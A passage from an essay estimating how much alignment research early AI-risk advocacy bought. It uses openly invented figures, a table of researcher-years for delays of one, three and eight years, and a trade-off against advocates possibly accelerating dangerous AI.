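A one-year delay is plausible if most people were nearly ready. Musk was worried before he read Bostrom, senior researchers had been discussing the problem since 2009, and a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, a top Go player, in March 2016. A three-year delay allows time for someone else to rediscover Good and Vinge and write a persuasive book. An eight-year delay, which puts the shift in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, is plausible if most people do not fear a machine until it talks to them. Hinton went public only that year, although advocates had been making the case for two decades.

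To turn a delay into a quantity of research, assume that the shift gave the field 20 extra full-time researchers in 2015 and that their number then grew by 30% a year. These figures are invented for illustration. Over *n* years the extra work comes to:

researcher-years = 20 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3

That is about 852 for the ten years to the end of 2024. The loss from a later start depends on how fast the field would then have grown. At one extreme, it would have matched the real field's size from the day it started and lost only the work of the missing years. At the other, it would have started with 20 people and never caught up.

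| Delay without advocacy | Date of the shift | Researcher-years gained if a late field catches up at once | Researcher-years gained if it never catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2016 | 20 | 212 |
| 3 years | January 2018 | 80 | 501 |
| 8 years | January 2023 | 477 | 806 |

The answers differ by a factor of forty. The speed of catching up matters about as much as the length of the delay. A one-year delay with no catching up causes a larger loss than a three-year delay with instant catching up. A field that starts a year late and never catches up loses the equivalent of its latest and largest year, when it would have had 212 people, rather than its first, when it had 20.

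The lower figure is probably more accurate for the eight-year case. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so a field that started after ChatGPT would have found recruits quickly. But it could not have hired people with eight years' experience, and the calculation treats a beginner's year as equal to an expert's.

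The table also leaves out the companies. If advocates helped DeepMind find money and gave Altman and Musk a reason to start OpenAI, they may have brought dangerous AI closer as well:

change in time to prepare = years by which safety work came sooner − years by which dangerous AI comes sooner

Suppose the advocates brought dangerous AI forward by two years, another invented figure. If technologists would have started worrying one year later without them, the advocates left the world one year less to prepare. If the delay would have been three years, they gained the world one year, and if it would have been eight, they gained it six. The eight-year case assumes that ChatGPT would have appeared on time without the advocates. If it would have appeared two years later, and technologists would have started worrying two years later as a result, the gain would be eight years. On these assumptions,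 the advocates did harm only in the one-year case, where technologists were about to start worrying anyway.
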